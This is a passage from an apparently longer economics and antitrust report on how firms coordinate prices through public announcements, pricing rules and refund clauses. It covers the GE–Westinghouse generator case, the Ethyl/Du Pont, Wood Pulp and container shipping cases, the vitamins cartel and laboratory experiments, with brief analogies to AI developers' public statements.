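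Bonatti shows why this matters with an example in which utilities place four orders each quarter and each firm charges either 3 or 2 per order. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm wins all four orders and earns 8. If the prices are the same, each firm wins two orders half the time, and one firm wins all four by chance the other half. On average, each firm earns 6 if both charge the high price and 4 if both charge the low price.

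If the firms can see each other's prices, a firm that cuts its price gains 2 this quarter and loses 2 in every later quarter. Both firms will keep the high price as long as the interest rate is below 100 percent a quarter.

If they can see only their orders, a firm that wins nothing cannot tell whether its rival cut its price or was lucky. The firms have to start a price war whenever one of them wins everything, because otherwise a price cut would go unpunished. But this means that even two firms that never cheat have a 50 percent chance of starting a price war each quarter. If a price war lasts forever and the quarterly interest rate is r, the two courses are worth:

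Hold back: 6 + 4/r + 2/(1 + 2r)

Cut the price: 8 + 4/r

Since 2/(1 + 2r) is always less than 2, cutting the price is better at any interest rate. The example exaggerates GE's problem, because some bids were public and chance probably produced such lopsided results less often. But it suggests that GE had more to gain from making prices visible than from threatening Westinghouse.

### What GE announced

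Large generators were custom-made, so two machines rarely had the same price, even if both sellers priced equally high. The OECD notes that firms in such markets cannot easily tell whether a price difference comes from cheating or from different products. GE began by rewriting its price book with simpler formulas, standard features and worked examples. It published the book, and anyone could then calculate the book price of a particular machine.

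GE also lowered its book prices significantly and announced that it would charge every customer the book price times a single multiplier, initially 0.76. A generator listed at $10 million would sell for $7.6 million. Settling terms on many different machines now required choosing only one number. *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (Salop, 1982), a Federal Trade Commission working paper, compares such schemes to a car repair shop that charges an hourly rate and takes the hours for each job from a standard manual. If every shop uses the same manual, the hourly rate is the only price they can compete on.

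GE published a list of all its orders and price quotations from the previous several months so that others could check its compliance. Westinghouse could compare the list with the book and also see what GE had offered customers who had not yet decided.

The last part of the policy was a price-protection clause. If GE lowered its prices within six months of a sale, it would give the earlier buyer the same reduction. GE hired the accounting firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell to audit its compliance with this promise, and announced the whole policy in press releases and letters to customers.

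### How the refund clause made discounts expensive

Suppose a manufacturer builds generators for $8 million each and sells them for $10 million. A utility will buy from a rival unless the manufacturer takes $500,000 off the price. Without a refund clause, the manufacturer should agree, because it will earn $1.5 million on an order it would otherwise lose. With the clause, it also owes $500,000 for every generator it sold in the previous six months.

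| Generators sold in the previous six months | Refunds owed | Net gain from the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1.5 million |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $0 |
| 10 | $5 million | −$3.5 million |

More generally, if the profit on a full-price sale is m and the firm has n recent buyers, a discount of x is worthwhile only if m − x is greater than nx, so x must be less than m/(n + 1). With ten recent buyers, the manufacturer in the example could profitably offer a discount of no more than about $180,000, less than 2 percent of the price.

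A promise never to discount would be cheap talk if GE could break it without penalty. The refund clause gave GE a reason to keep the promise regardless of what Westinghouse did. In the earlier example of detection lags, a firm gained 8 a period by competing while its rival held back. If the firm had to pay more than 8 a period in refunds, it would have no reason to compete, however long its rival took to respond.

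Customers could also enforce the clause, so GE had in effect arranged for its own buyers to punish it for discounting. Salop points out that a court will uphold a refund promise in a sales contract, and that the buyer has a financial reason to look for discounts and to sue. Firms that restrain competition by mutual understanding normally cannot go to court to enforce that understanding.

Utilities had a reason to accept this role. Each one benefited from the clause, since a generator took many months to deliver and prices might fall before then. The harm fell mainly on other buyers, who found it harder to get a discount. Salop suggests that a court might call this a "free rider effect in reverse". Many utilities were also in regulated markets where they could recover their costs from their customers, so they may have had less reason to resist high prices.

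The penalty is smallest when a manufacturer has sold little in the past six months, as the first row of the table shows. That is also when it is most likely to offer a discount to win an order. The clause would therefore have worked best in steady markets, but demand for generators was volatile.

### Westinghouse follows, and prices fall and recover

Westinghouse began using GE's price book and adopted the 0.76 multiplier, but it did not immediately adopt the rest of the policy. Until it did, GE lacked the same means of checking that Westinghouse was keeping to the terms, and Westinghouse faced no penalty for departing from them.

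This left GE in an awkward position, because the refund clause applied even if GE was only matching a rival's discount. In one of Salop's examples, a firm that adopts such a clause alone keeps its price high while its rival charges somewhat less. Compared with neither firm having a clause, the first firm's profit rises from 70 to 80 and the rival's from 70 to 130.

In June 1964, GE suspected that Westinghouse was cutting prices and reduced its own multiplier. This was an expensive response, because GE's policy would have required it to pay refunds to everyone who had bought a generator in the previous six months. GE had also promised to charge all customers the same price, so the cut applied to every one of them.

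Westinghouse responded in July by announcing a price increase, publishing its outstanding orders and quotations, and introducing its own price-protection clause. By September, prices had returned to their pre-June level. Bonatti gives this sequence but does not say whether Westinghouse had really been discounting. GE may have punished a rival that had not been discounting, a mistake that the published orders would make less likely.

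The quick recovery is good evidence that each firm was responding to the other, but a poor basis for estimating how much utilities overpaid, because it covers only about four months and does not show what prices would have been without the policies. GE had also lowered its book prices when it introduced the policy, so the multiplier could return to its old level without prices returning to those of the 1950s.

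### A published rule compared with a published price

Westinghouse could learn more from GE's policy than from a published price, which covers only one product. It could work out what GE would charge for any generator covered by the book, including one that no utility had yet ordered, and predict how GE would treat a customer who asked for a discount. The two companies could also keep using the same rule from one order to the next.

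A standing rule also makes a breach easier to identify. If two firms have only an informal understanding that prices should be high, they may disagree about whether a particular sale was too cheap. Under the GE policy, any sale below the book price times the multiplier broke the rule. Some AI companies also publish rules for their own conduct, in safety frameworks that cover safeguards rather than prices.

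Harrington compares collusion to a contract with "if–then" clauses for what happens when a firm does not do its part. GE's published policy had such a clause for GE itself, which required it to pay refunds if it cut prices. GE did not announce how it would respond if Westinghouse cut prices, and Westinghouse learned the response from GE's lower multiplier in June 1964.

A pricing rule still leaves other ways to compete. A manufacturer could guarantee that its generator would use less fuel, for example, or offer cheaper spare parts. Either would in effect have been a discount that the multiplier did not cover.

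### The Justice Department's case and the 1977 decree

The Justice Department treated the two policies as an agreement and did not need to show that the companies had met. Under its theory, GE set out the terms in its publications, and Westinghouse accepted them by adopting the same policy. Salop notes that the department alleged the refund clauses had helped the firms coordinate. In December 1976, Business Week called the outcome a victory against "a pricing arrangement so indirect that the supposed conspirators never even met".

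The companies had a plausible defence. A firm may lawfully copy its rival's public prices, and customers benefited from a clear price book and protection against later price cuts. The 1962 judgment had also barred the manufacturers from price discrimination, which gave GE an ordinary reason to charge every customer the same prices. It is harder to explain why Westinghouse would price its own machines from GE's book, since the two firms presumably had different costs. Westinghouse also decided to publish its quotations and adopt the refund clause just after GE's price cut, which looks more like a response to GE than a service to utilities.

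No court decided between these explanations. GE and Westinghouse agreed to change the 1962 judgment before any witness had testified, and neither admitted breaking the law. Judge McGlynn entered the new terms for GE on 19 September 1977 in *United States v. General Electric Co* (1977). The terms for Westinghouse, in *United States v. Westinghouse Electric Corp* (1977), were identical.

The decree banned each part of the 1963 policy. The companies could no longer offer price protection or make any agreement that imposed "any penalty or disadvantage" on them for giving a later customer a better price. They could not show their price books to outsiders, quote a price as a percentage of the book price, or publish collections of recent bids. They also could not publish information intended to communicate "an invitation to agree, or willingness to agree" on prices.

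The companies also had to replace their price books. Each new book had to reflect the company's own costs and could not draw on any book in use since 20 May 1963. It also could not differ from an old book by a uniform percentage, because a rival who knew that percentage could still have used the old book to predict prices. The companies had to number every copy and record who received it.

The decree covered policies as well as prices. It prohibited the companies from telling outsiders how they negotiated, what formula they used to set prices, or their policy on performance guarantees. This suggests that the government saw the standing rule itself as a problem, since a rival that knows the rule can predict unpublished prices. Most of the restrictions were to last fifteen years.

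This secrecy was workable because a generator maker, unlike an airline, can quote its price privately to the one customer that wants the product. Under the 1977 decree, GE and Westinghouse could still charge a particular customer any price and cut their prices to meet competition. A utility could also show one company the other's bid before awarding the order, but only so that the company could verify the utility's description of that bid.

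## Advance notice of price rises: petrol additives, wood pulp and container shipping

The 1977 decree stopped General Electric and Westinghouse from publishing the rules behind their prices. Most companies that announce prices just tell customers the next price and when it will start. Buyers often want this notice, so authorities have found it harder to challenge than the airlines' ticket dates. Makers of petrol additives in the United States and wood pulp producers in Europe persuaded courts to overturn decisions against them. Container shipping lines settled a later European case by changing what they announced.

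### Lead additives for petrol

Oil refiners used to add lead compounds to petrol to prevent engine knock, which happens when the fuel ignites too early. Ethyl was the only American producer until Du Pont entered the market in 1948. PPG and Nalco followed in the 1960s, but Du Pont and Ethyl still had 72 percent of the market in 1974. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's decision in *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C* (1984), the compounds were nearly identical and refiners would buy about the same amount whatever they cost. New competitors were also unlikely, because new cars needed unleaded petrol and demand for the compounds was falling fast.

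The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged four practices in 1979. All four producers gave customers 30 days' notice of a price increase, usually because their contracts required it, and Ethyl and Du Pont often added a few days more. The producers also announced increases in the press. Ethyl and Du Pont had most-favoured-customer clauses in their contracts, which required them to offer any discount for one refiner to all the others. Finally, all four quoted delivered prices, which included transport.

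An FTC working paper describes two supposed effects of these practices: advance notice and delivered prices helped the producers settle on the same list prices, and the clauses and delivered prices discouraged discounts. The FTC argued that Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition", also covered practices that each company had adopted independently. It did not claim that the producers had agreed to adopt them.

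Commissioner Pertschuk (1983), writing for the majority in *Opinion of the Commission*, explained how a few extra days' notice let producers raise prices on the same date. Each producer had to give its customers 30 days' notice. If Ethyl announced an increase exactly 30 days ahead and Du Pont took three days to respond, Du Pont could not raise its price until three days after Ethyl. When Ethyl gave 35 days' notice, Du Pont had five days to respond and could still match Ethyl's date. Of the 24 increases between 1974 and 1979, 20 took effect on the same day at all four companies.

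In March 1977, Ethyl and Du Pont announced price increases at the same time, but Du Pont's was larger. An Ethyl memo noted that "competition must reply by Friday". On Thursday a trade newspaper quoted an Ethyl spokesman saying the company had no immediate plans for "further adjustment". On Friday Du Pont reduced its increase to match Ethyl's. PPG and Nalco apparently heard about Du Pont's announcement only on Monday, too late to raise their prices on the same date, so Ethyl postponed its own increase by three days. The companies had settled the terms and signalled their acceptance before any refiner paid a higher price.

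That August, Du Pont gave only 31 days' notice, on the advice of a lawyer concerned about antitrust liability. Ethyl could not match the increase on the same date and announced a smaller one, and Du Pont came down to Ethyl's figure. Du Pont then went back to longer notice, which its marketing manager said provided time "to test what the competitive reaction would be". Although it happened only once, the August episode is the closest thing in the case to an experiment, and refiners paid less when the notice was shorter.

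Evidence before the FTC also showed that Ethyl and Du Pont often cited their most-favoured-customer clauses when they refused to give a refiner a discount. In 1977 Ethyl's chairman asked whether there might be a "free-for-all" if Du Pont dropped its clause. General Electric's refund promise had worked similarly, except that it covered past buyers.

Pertschuk and his colleagues accepted the 30 days' notice, which let refiners order ahead at the old price, although Du Pont's guidelines limited such orders to four to six weeks' normal supply. They also cleared the press announcements. For 18 of the 24 increases, at least one competitor had first heard of the increase from a customer, and pricing did not change after the producers largely stopped issuing press releases in 1977. The FTC's order applied only to Ethyl and Du Pont. It banned the extra days and the clauses, and required both companies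 to offer refiners a price that excluded transport.

The appeals court set the order aside in February 1984. It held that where there was no agreement, even a tacit one, the FTC had to show some sign of oppressive conduct for a practice to be unfair. This could be evidence that the company had an anticompetitive purpose, or that it had no independent, legitimate business reason for what it did. The judges found no such evidence. Ethyl had introduced the practices before 1948, while it still had no competitors to coordinate with. Notice helped refiners plan their purchases, and the clauses assured small refiners that large ones were not paying less.

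The court also doubted that the practices had reduced competition. Nalco sold more than 80 percent of its output at a discount, and the share of PPG's output sold at a discount reached 58 percent in 1979. Ethyl and Du Pont competed by offering refiners free equipment and other services. One of the three judges agreed that the evidence was too weak but would have left open how far Section 5 reaches.

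The court's argument from history is weakest for notice beyond 30 days. Pertschuk noted that Ethyl had apparently given only 30 days' notice when it was the sole producer, and that the longer notice developed later. A former Du Pont marketing director also testified that one reason for the longer notice was to give "our competitors a chance to respond". This testimony is evidence of purpose, which was relevant under the court's own test.

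The court has the better argument about the effect of the extra days. On four occasions the producers' starting dates differed by a day or two, and their list prices still ended up the same. A producer could also line up the dates by postponing its own, as Ethyl did in March 1977. A ban on the extra days would probably have made coordination slightly riskier without preventing it.

### Wood pulp

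European competition law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as anticompetitive agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an agreement. In 1984 the European Commission, which enforces this law, decided that forty producers of wood pulp and three trade associations had coordinated prices. It fined 36 of them between 50,000 and 500,000 ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. The resulting European Court of Justice judgment, *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), is known to lawyers as *Wood Pulp*.

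Shortly before each quarter, producers told their customers and agents the prices they wanted for each type of pulp, usually in dollars. The trade press generally published these prices. Paper makers often bought under contracts lasting up to five years, which guaranteed them a minimum quantity each quarter at no more than the announced price. They could still negotiate a lower price.

The European Commission did not make clear whether it regarded the announcements as the offence or only as evidence that the producers had colluded beforehand, so the Court considered both possibilities. It decided that the announcements were not themselves an offence, because announcing a price to customers does not make a producer any less uncertain about what its competitors will do next.

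This reasoning applies better to the first producer to announce than to the last. A producer that waits knows what its competitors intend to charge, and it can show that it agrees by announcing the same price. But the announced price was only a maximum, so a competitor could not tell from it how much of a discount each paper maker would get.

The second possibility required proof of earlier contact. The European Commission had telexes and other documents that referred to contacts between some producers, but the Court excluded them because the Commission could not specify which producers and periods each document concerned. The remaining evidence was the producers' parallel conduct. They all used the quarterly system, announced prices at nearly the same time and often named the same price. The Court held that such conduct proves concertation only if concertation is "the only plausible explanation"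 for it. Firms are free to adapt intelligently to what they see and expect their competitors to do, which is the European counterpart of lawful conscious parallelism.

The Court appointed its own experts to look for other explanations. They reported that buyers had demanded the quarterly system after the Second World War. Pulp made up 50 to 75 percent of the cost of paper, so paper makers wanted to know the highest price they might have to pay before they set their own prices. The quarter was a compromise between paper makers, who would have liked longer notice, and producers, who wanted to be able to raise prices when the market improved.

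The experts also thought the timing could be explained without a secret arrangement, because producers could quickly learn what the others had announced. Each paper maker bought from several producers and often told one what another was charging, especially when prices were falling. Some producers bought pulp from competitors to make paper, and some agents worked for several producers at once. News of a price could spread by telephone and telex within days or even hours.

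Identical prices were harder to explain because, as the European Commission pointed out, the producers had different costs and no single company regularly led the others. The experts replied that a producer would hesitate to raise or cut its price alone. If it raised its price, its competitors would keep theirs down and take its customers. If it cut its price, competitors with spare capacity would do the same, and paper makers would not buy enough extra pulp to make up for the lower price. Prices could therefore stay unchanged for long periods, as they did in 1975 and 1976. They rose quickly in a shortage, when each producer knew that its competitors had no spare capacity.

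Some facts counted directly against a cartel. Market shares had shifted between 1975 and 1981, and producers outside the alleged group supplied about 40 percent of the pulp used in the Community. The European Commission said it had not pursued these outsiders because they only followed the others' prices. The Court found this inconsistent, since the Commission had treated announcing the same price as proof of coordination by the producers it did pursue.

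The Court concluded that concertation was not the only plausible explanation and annulled the finding on announced prices. It had already annulled a separate finding on the prices customers actually paid, because the producers had not had a fair chance to answer it.

Despite the judgment, paper makers may have paid more than competitive prices, since conscious parallelism can also keep prices high. The quarterly system could have reduced competition even though buyers had asked for it. Pertschuk had argued in the Ethyl case that a practice adopted for harmless reasons can have this effect once other firms adopt it. The rule mainly protects producers from liability when ordinary market conditions could explain their behaviour, but it also lets some coordination continue.

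### Container shipping

The European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) concerned fourteen shipping lines that regularly announced "general rate increases". Each announcement named a route, a starting date and an increase in dollars per twenty-foot container. It did not give the total price. One carrier would announce an increase three to five weeks ahead, and others would follow over the next days and weeks. This is how they announced increases for 1 November 2012 on routes from East Asia to Europe:

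| Date of announcement | Carriers | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 September | OOCL, UASC, CSCL, ZIM | $500–525 |
| 28 September–2 October | Coscon, Hapag-Lloyd, MSC, NYK, Evergreen, HMM, Maersk | $500–550 |
| 10–25 October | CMA CGM, Hanjin, MOL | $500 |

According to the European Commission, a carrier could use such an announcement to test whether its competitors also wanted to raise prices. If enough of them responded with similar increases, customers would have few alternatives; otherwise the carrier could back out at no cost, as an airline could before a first ticket date. Carriers sometimes changed their announcements, possibly to match their competitors'.

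The carriers said that the announcements were an efficient way to inform customers, particularly new ones. The European Commission doubted this, because a customer who knew only the increase could not compare carriers' prices, and could not rely on the increase because the carrier might revise it. The carriers never announced a decrease, although prices were often falling and a lower price would have done more to attract new customers.

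The European Commission did not try to measure how much the announcements raised prices. It regarded the exchange of pricing intentions as a restriction of competition "by object", which is harmful enough by nature that nobody has to prove its effects. The effects may not have been large. The carriers went through seven to twelve rounds of increases a year from 2009 to 2015. At $500 each, seven increases would have added $3,500 a year to the price of shipping a container if they had all lasted. Prices were generally depressed, so most of the increases must have disappeared quickly.

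This suggests that the carriers could settle terms and signal assent through their announcements but had trouble with compliance. They negotiated individually with many customers, and a shippers' association said published prices were far higher than actual ones.

The carriers denied any infringement but offered commitments, which the European Commission made binding for three years from December 2016. They promised to stop announcing the size of an increase without the price itself. A carrier did not have to publish prices, but if it did, it had to give the five main parts of the price, which made up about 90 percent of the total. It could not announce prices more than 31 days before they took effect, because few customers booked earlier than that. It also could not charge more than the price it had announced. The restrictions did not apply to individual negotiations or to messages to customers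 who already had a rate agreement.

In effect, these commitments made container announcements more like the quarterly pulp prices, because a customer would learn the most it could have to pay and could plan around that. Pulp buyers had asked for a ceiling price and received one, whereas shipping customers had until then received only a statement of intent. The case may therefore be less of a break with *Wood Pulp* than Monckton Chambers, a set of London barristers, suggested in *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016), which called it a significant departure. But the legal reasoning did change. In 1993 the Court had said that a firm making an announcement remains uncertain about its competitors, while the European Commission now emphasised how much those competitors learn about the firm.

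A binding maximum prevents a carrier from charging more than it announced, however, but not from abandoning an increase. Suppose the current price is $1,000 and a carrier announces a maximum of $1,500. If its competitors do not follow, it can keep charging $1,000 and lose nothing. A competitor that announces $1,200 is worse off, since it cannot charge more than that during the period it has specified. The ceiling therefore gives carriers a reason to announce high prices and discount them later. The 1994 airline decree dealt with this more directly by requiring fares to be on sale.

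The shippers' association had also warned that carriers might coordinate through the new announcements. The European Commission thought this unlikely, partly because most carriers did not publish their full prices and had no obvious reason to start. That is reasonable, but it means the commitments worked mainly by ending the old announcements. Customers would get better information only if carriers chose to provide it.

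### Three ways to test an announcement

The three cases turned on different questions, and the answers do not always point the same way.

| Case | Did customers use the information? | Did it bind the seller? | Was there an independent reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead additives | Yes, to order ahead at the old price | No, the seller could change or cancel the increase | Yes, according to the court |
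| Wood pulp | Yes, to estimate costs | Yes, as a maximum for contract customers | Yes, buyers had asked for the system |
| Container shipping | Very little, in the European Commission's view | No | The carriers said so, but the European Commission doubted it |

A company can fairly easily show that it had an independent reason for making an announcement, because almost any announcement is useful to someone and the company can usually find a customer who will say so. The American court's test is therefore generous to companies, although it makes clear what they may do. The *Wood Pulp* rule requires more evidence about the market as a whole, but producers also get the benefit of any doubt.

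The length of a notice period can be judged by how much it helps customers. In the Ethyl case, refiners could plan their purchases with 30 days' notice, and a few more days probably helped them very little. Those extra days were much more useful to competitors that needed to match the starting date. The FTC tried to distinguish them from the first 30 days, but the court rejected the distinction because there was no proof that the extra days had affected competition.

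Whether an announcement binds the seller is usually the easiest question to answer, because it depends on the wording and on what the seller later does. The type of commitment also matters. A maximum price protects customers who need to plan, but a company can still use it to propose an increase to competitors at little risk. A promise to sell at exactly the announced price would make that proposal expensive, but it would also stop customers from negotiating discounts.

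### European guidance since 2023

The European Commission (2023) returned to public announcements in its Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it applies competition law to cooperation between competitors. Under the Guidelines, a public announcement can still infringe the law, because competitors may use it to signal their intentions. HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) identifies the benefit to consumers as key to the assessment, as it was in the container case. One example in the Guidelines, noted in Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange*, is a company that announces its future pricing intentions without committing itself to them.

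According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines information exchange*, the Guidelines also say that information is usually not commercially sensitive if competitors and customers can both easily obtain it, but that information is not really public if the cost of obtaining it puts people off. The American government had made a similar point about the airlines' fare database, which travel agents could search only with difficulty.

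When a company receives sensitive information from a competitor, the European Commission presumes that the company will use it unless it actively shows otherwise, such as by saying that it does not want the information or by reporting it to the authorities. HSF Kramer describes this as a general rule for exchanges between competitors. It is hard to see how a company could apply the rule to a newspaper announcement, which it cannot avoid receiving.

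The Guidelines set out enforcement policy and cannot overrule *Wood Pulp*. The European Commission nevertheless intends to examine public signalling more closely, according to *Cartels 2025* (Kmiecik, Burton and Gordley, 2025). A company whose announcements give customers a price they can rely on has a good defence under either approach. A company that announces only its intentions is less safe, even though the container case ended without a finding that anyone broke the law.

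The consumer-benefit test is harder to apply when a company is mainly addressing its shareholders. Investors may need to know that the company plans to raise prices or cut output in order to value its shares, but customers may gain nothing from hearing it. Van Bael & Bellis (2023) warned that the test could make it hard for companies to explain their plans on earnings calls. In the container case, the commitments offered by Hamburg Süd, one of the carriers, did not apply to financial information.

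## Whether announcements are enough: the vitamins cartels and laboratory markets

In most of the cases so far, it was unclear whether the companies had coordinated through their announcements alone or had also talked in private. The makers of bulk vitamins, however, admitted to meeting regularly to fix prices while they announced increases in the trade press. Economists have also set up laboratory markets in which they control whether sellers can talk, announce prices or do neither.

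### The vitamin makers' announcements

In the 1990s the Swiss drug company Roche and twenty other manufacturers fixed the prices of sixteen vitamin products. Managers met every quarter to compare sales. Once a year they divided up the next year's sales and, if they wanted higher prices, decided when to raise them and which company would go first.

In *Cartel price announcements*, Marshall, Marx and Raiff (2008) searched two American trade weeklies from 1970 to 2001 for announcements about six of these vitamins. They tracked four of the six in both human and animal-feed grades. Roche and its main rival, the German company BASF, pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of all six from 1990 or 1991 onward. But the announcements had already changed around 1985, so they need to be compared across three periods.

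| | Before 1985 | 1985 to the admitted cartel | Admitted cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche and BASF announced the same price within 90 days | 0 of 15 announcements | 48 of 61 | 52 of 71 |
| Firms announced the price at least a week ahead (data to 1994) | 5% | 43% | 49% |

Before 1985 Roche made most of the announcements, and usually nobody matched them. Firms also publicly undercut each other. In March 1980 Roche and Merck announced a vitamin C price of $11.00, and in May Takeda announced $10.90. After 1985 the companies made far more announcements and took turns leading. For one type of vitamin A used in animal feed, the leaders of six consecutive joint announcements from late 1989 were Roche, BASF, Rhône-Poulenc, BASF, Roche and BASF.

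Marshall and colleagues also tested what made a new announcement more likely in a given month. After 1985, the likelihood rose quickly during the first six months after the previous announcement. Neither higher oil prices, which raised the cost of making vitamins, nor growth in the number of animals raised for meat had a clear effect. During the admitted cartel, announcements also followed a quarterly pattern, as the meetings did. However, in the late 1980s announcements became more likely after the dollar fell against the German mark, which fits a more innocent explanation because the fall raised German producers' costs in dollars.

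The authors conclude that at least some of the firms were probably colluding by 1985. The authors had worked for buyers suing the cartel, and Marshall was the buyers' expert on whether the collusion had started earlier than the companies admitted. Connor (2006), in *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracy*, also dates the first steps to 1985, but adds that the firms had to renegotiate in 1988 and 1989.

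The firms' efforts in the late 1980s did not work well for every vitamin. When Roche invited BASF into the vitamin C cartel, it said it had been trying to raise the price "for the past 4 or 5 years". In *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, Igami and Sugaya (2021) quote this remark from the European Commission's decision and add that Roche had little success. If the firms were not yet meeting about vitamin C, this is evidence that public signals were too weak to raise its price, but if they were already meeting, the period is not evidence of what announcements achieve alone.

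### Why a cartel that meets still makes announcements

The vitamin makers did not need the trade press for any of the four tasks of coordination. They settled terms and agreed to them at the meetings. They monitored compliance by reporting their sales to one another and checking the figures against customs statistics. This was fairly easy because each company made a given vitamin at only one or two plants, usually in its home country. A company that sold more than its share had to buy the excess amount the following year from one that had sold less. Announcements could not have replaced these checks, because the contracts were private and rivals could not see the prices customers actually paid.

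Marshall and colleagues argue that the announcements were mainly useful for persuading buyers to accept price increases. A buyer who receives a private notice of an increase may suspect that its competitors are paying less, and look for another supplier. It has less reason to do either if every supplier has publicly announced the same increase.

Advance notice of a price increase helps a cartel that divides up sales, because the sellers can see how buyers react and withdraw the increase before anyone switches supplier. In the paper's model, two sellers charge the same price, and buyers either accept an increase and stay with their usual supplier or resist it and switch to the other one. If the sellers had agreed on shares of 60 and 40 percent, resistance would reverse the shares, and the seller that gained sales would have to compensate the other. Buyers are more likely to resist a large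 increase, so the cartel does better to raise prices in small steps.

The authors then ask what the same two sellers would do without an agreement. The smaller one would never lead, and advance notice would not raise profits, because the smaller seller would withdraw its announcement at the last moment and undercut the larger one. They therefore treat long notice and rotating leaders as signs of a cartel. However, the sellers in their model compete only once, so neither has to fear later retaliation. The makers of lead additives also gave long notice and matched each other's price increases, yet the Federal Trade Commission did not claim they had a secret agreement. Long notice alone is probably not enough to distinguish a cartel from tacit coordination.

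According to the European Commission, one vitamin maker announced a price increase first and the others followed, so that the increases "could be passed off, if challenged, as the result of price leadership". Someone who read only the trade press could not have known about the firms' meetings. Outsiders face the same difficulty with AI developers that make public statements and also talk privately.

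The companies could have made announcements without meeting, but they also met, which was a serious risk. Connor reports that the United States for the first time imprisoned several senior foreign executives for price fixing. The managers presumably expected to earn much less from announcements alone.

### Announcements and chat in the laboratory

Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, tested this with 242 students at Chapman University in California. Groups of two, three or four students sold an identical product to computerised buyers. In each round, every seller chose a price and the largest quantity it would sell. Each seller's first few units cost it 10 each, and the rest cost it 54 each.

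Competition should have brought the price down to 54 or 55. The most profitable common price was 102, which would have earned the sellers a combined 3,360 a round, compared with 1,056 at a price of 54. Each session lasted at least forty rounds and then had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, so nobody knew when it would end.

Some groups could not communicate. In others, each seller could announce one price before each round but did not have to charge it. The remaining groups could chat online for a minute before each round about almost anything except their identities and payments outside the laboratory. The experimenters also varied the costs in the two-seller markets, giving both sellers 12 cheap units or giving one 18 and the other 6.

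These are the average prices in rounds 21 to 40, after the students had had time to learn:

| Sellers | No communication | Price announcements | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, same costs | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two, different costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three, same costs | 56.3 | 57.7 | Not tested |
| Four, same costs | Not tested | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Announcements were enough to produce stable coordination only between two sellers with the same costs, and most of those pairs still did not achieve it. Five of the twelve pairs charged identical high prices, while another five stayed near the competitive price apart from some failed attempts to raise it. The outcomes were so divided that comparing group averages does not show a statistically reliable increase over the pairs that could not communicate. However, four of the pairs with announcements earned higher and steadier profits than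 any of the twelve pairs without them, which is better evidence that announcements had an effect.

When the two sellers had different costs, announcements reliably raised the average price, but the sellers charged the same price in only about 3 of the last 20 rounds. If they had settled on different prices instead, their profits would have been both high and stable, which they were not. The higher average may reflect repeated failed attempts to coordinate. With three or four sellers, announcements hardly raised prices above the competitive level.

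Harrington and colleagues attribute the effect of a third seller to what each seller has to believe about the others. A seller that announces a high price has to convince only one rival when there are two sellers, but when there are three, the second may believe the first yet doubt that the third does, and so expect to lose sales if it raises its own price. Poor monitoring does not seem to explain the failures, since every seller saw all the prices and sales after each round and could respond to breaches. However, the sellers could not settle terms and be sure that everyone had agreed to them.

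Sellers with different costs faced another problem. They had no obvious way to divide the market, and they could announce only a price when they might have needed to agree on quantities too. Most pairs solved this through chat. In one pair, the sellers charged 90 and 82, and the cheaper one limited itself to 42 units so that each earned 1,440 a round. In another, the sellers took turns, with one selling at 102 while the other stayed out of the market.

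Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that these results are hard to reconcile with the airline case, in which companies with different costs and networks seem to have coordinated through their filings. One likely reason for the difference is that the airlines could bargain for weeks and trade one route against another, whereas the students each made one announcement and then set their prices. The experiment therefore shows the limits of announcing a single price, but it does not test richer public messages such as a pricing rule or Valassis's conditional offer.

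Other experiments support the view that settling terms is the hard part. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that one non-binding exchange about future plans was enough for firms to divide a market almost perfectly. Letting firms see each competitor's recent conduct, which let them punish individual cheats, raised prices only slightly. Announcements can still have some effect without full coordination. *Experimental Tests of Consciously Parallel Behaviour in Oligopoly* (1998) found that non-binding announcements and price matching raised profit margins above the competitive level, but not to the level of a perfect cartel.

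### Coordinated list prices with free discounts

The laboratory buyers were computers whose purchases did not depend on announcements. Real buyers often negotiate, and a published price may change what they are willing to pay. This could answer the earlier objection that competitors cannot coordinate through list prices if every buyer receives a different secret discount. An American appeals court accepted that objection in a case about fibreglass insulation, calling list prices "an awkward facilitator of price collusion". But a March 2002 internal memo at Dow Chemical, which faced a similar claim over the ingredients of polyurethane, included the comment "It's Working!!!!!!!" after a list of recently announced price increases.

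Harrington and Ye (2019) discuss both cases in *Collusion Through Coordination of Announcements* and model how this could happen. In their model, each of two sellers knows whether its own costs are likely to be low or high, but buyers do not. Each seller announces "low" or "high", for example by publishing a low or high list price. Buyers then decide the most they will pay and negotiate with one seller or both.

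If the sellers compete, announcing low costs attracts more buyers, but those buyers bargain harder. A seller with low costs will accept harder bargaining to get more buyers, while one with high costs prefers fewer buyers who offer more. Buyers can therefore learn something about costs from the announcements. If the sellers collude, both always announce high costs. Buyers cannot tell whether the costs really are high, and if they think collusion is rare, they will mostly believe the announcements and offer more.

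The size of the effect depends on what buyers believe about costs. A buyer who values a unit at v and negotiates with one seller chooses an offer R to maximise

(v − R) × F(R),

where F(R) is the chance that the seller's cost is no more than R. Suppose costs range from 0 to 100, and F(R) is √(R/100) for a low-cost seller and (R/100)² for a high-cost one. These are versions of the cost patterns that Harrington and Ye use. The best offer is then v/3 to a low-cost seller and 2v/3 to a high-cost one. A buyer who values the unit at 90 will offer 30 after a low announcement, but 60 if both sellers announce high costs and it does not suspect collusion.

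The sellers never have to agree on a final price. They still accept any offer that covers their cost, and when a buyer negotiates with both, they compete as hard as before. Each can check the other's compliance by reading its list price. Each is tempted to announce low costs and attract all the buyers who negotiate with only one seller, but will resist if it cares enough about future profits.

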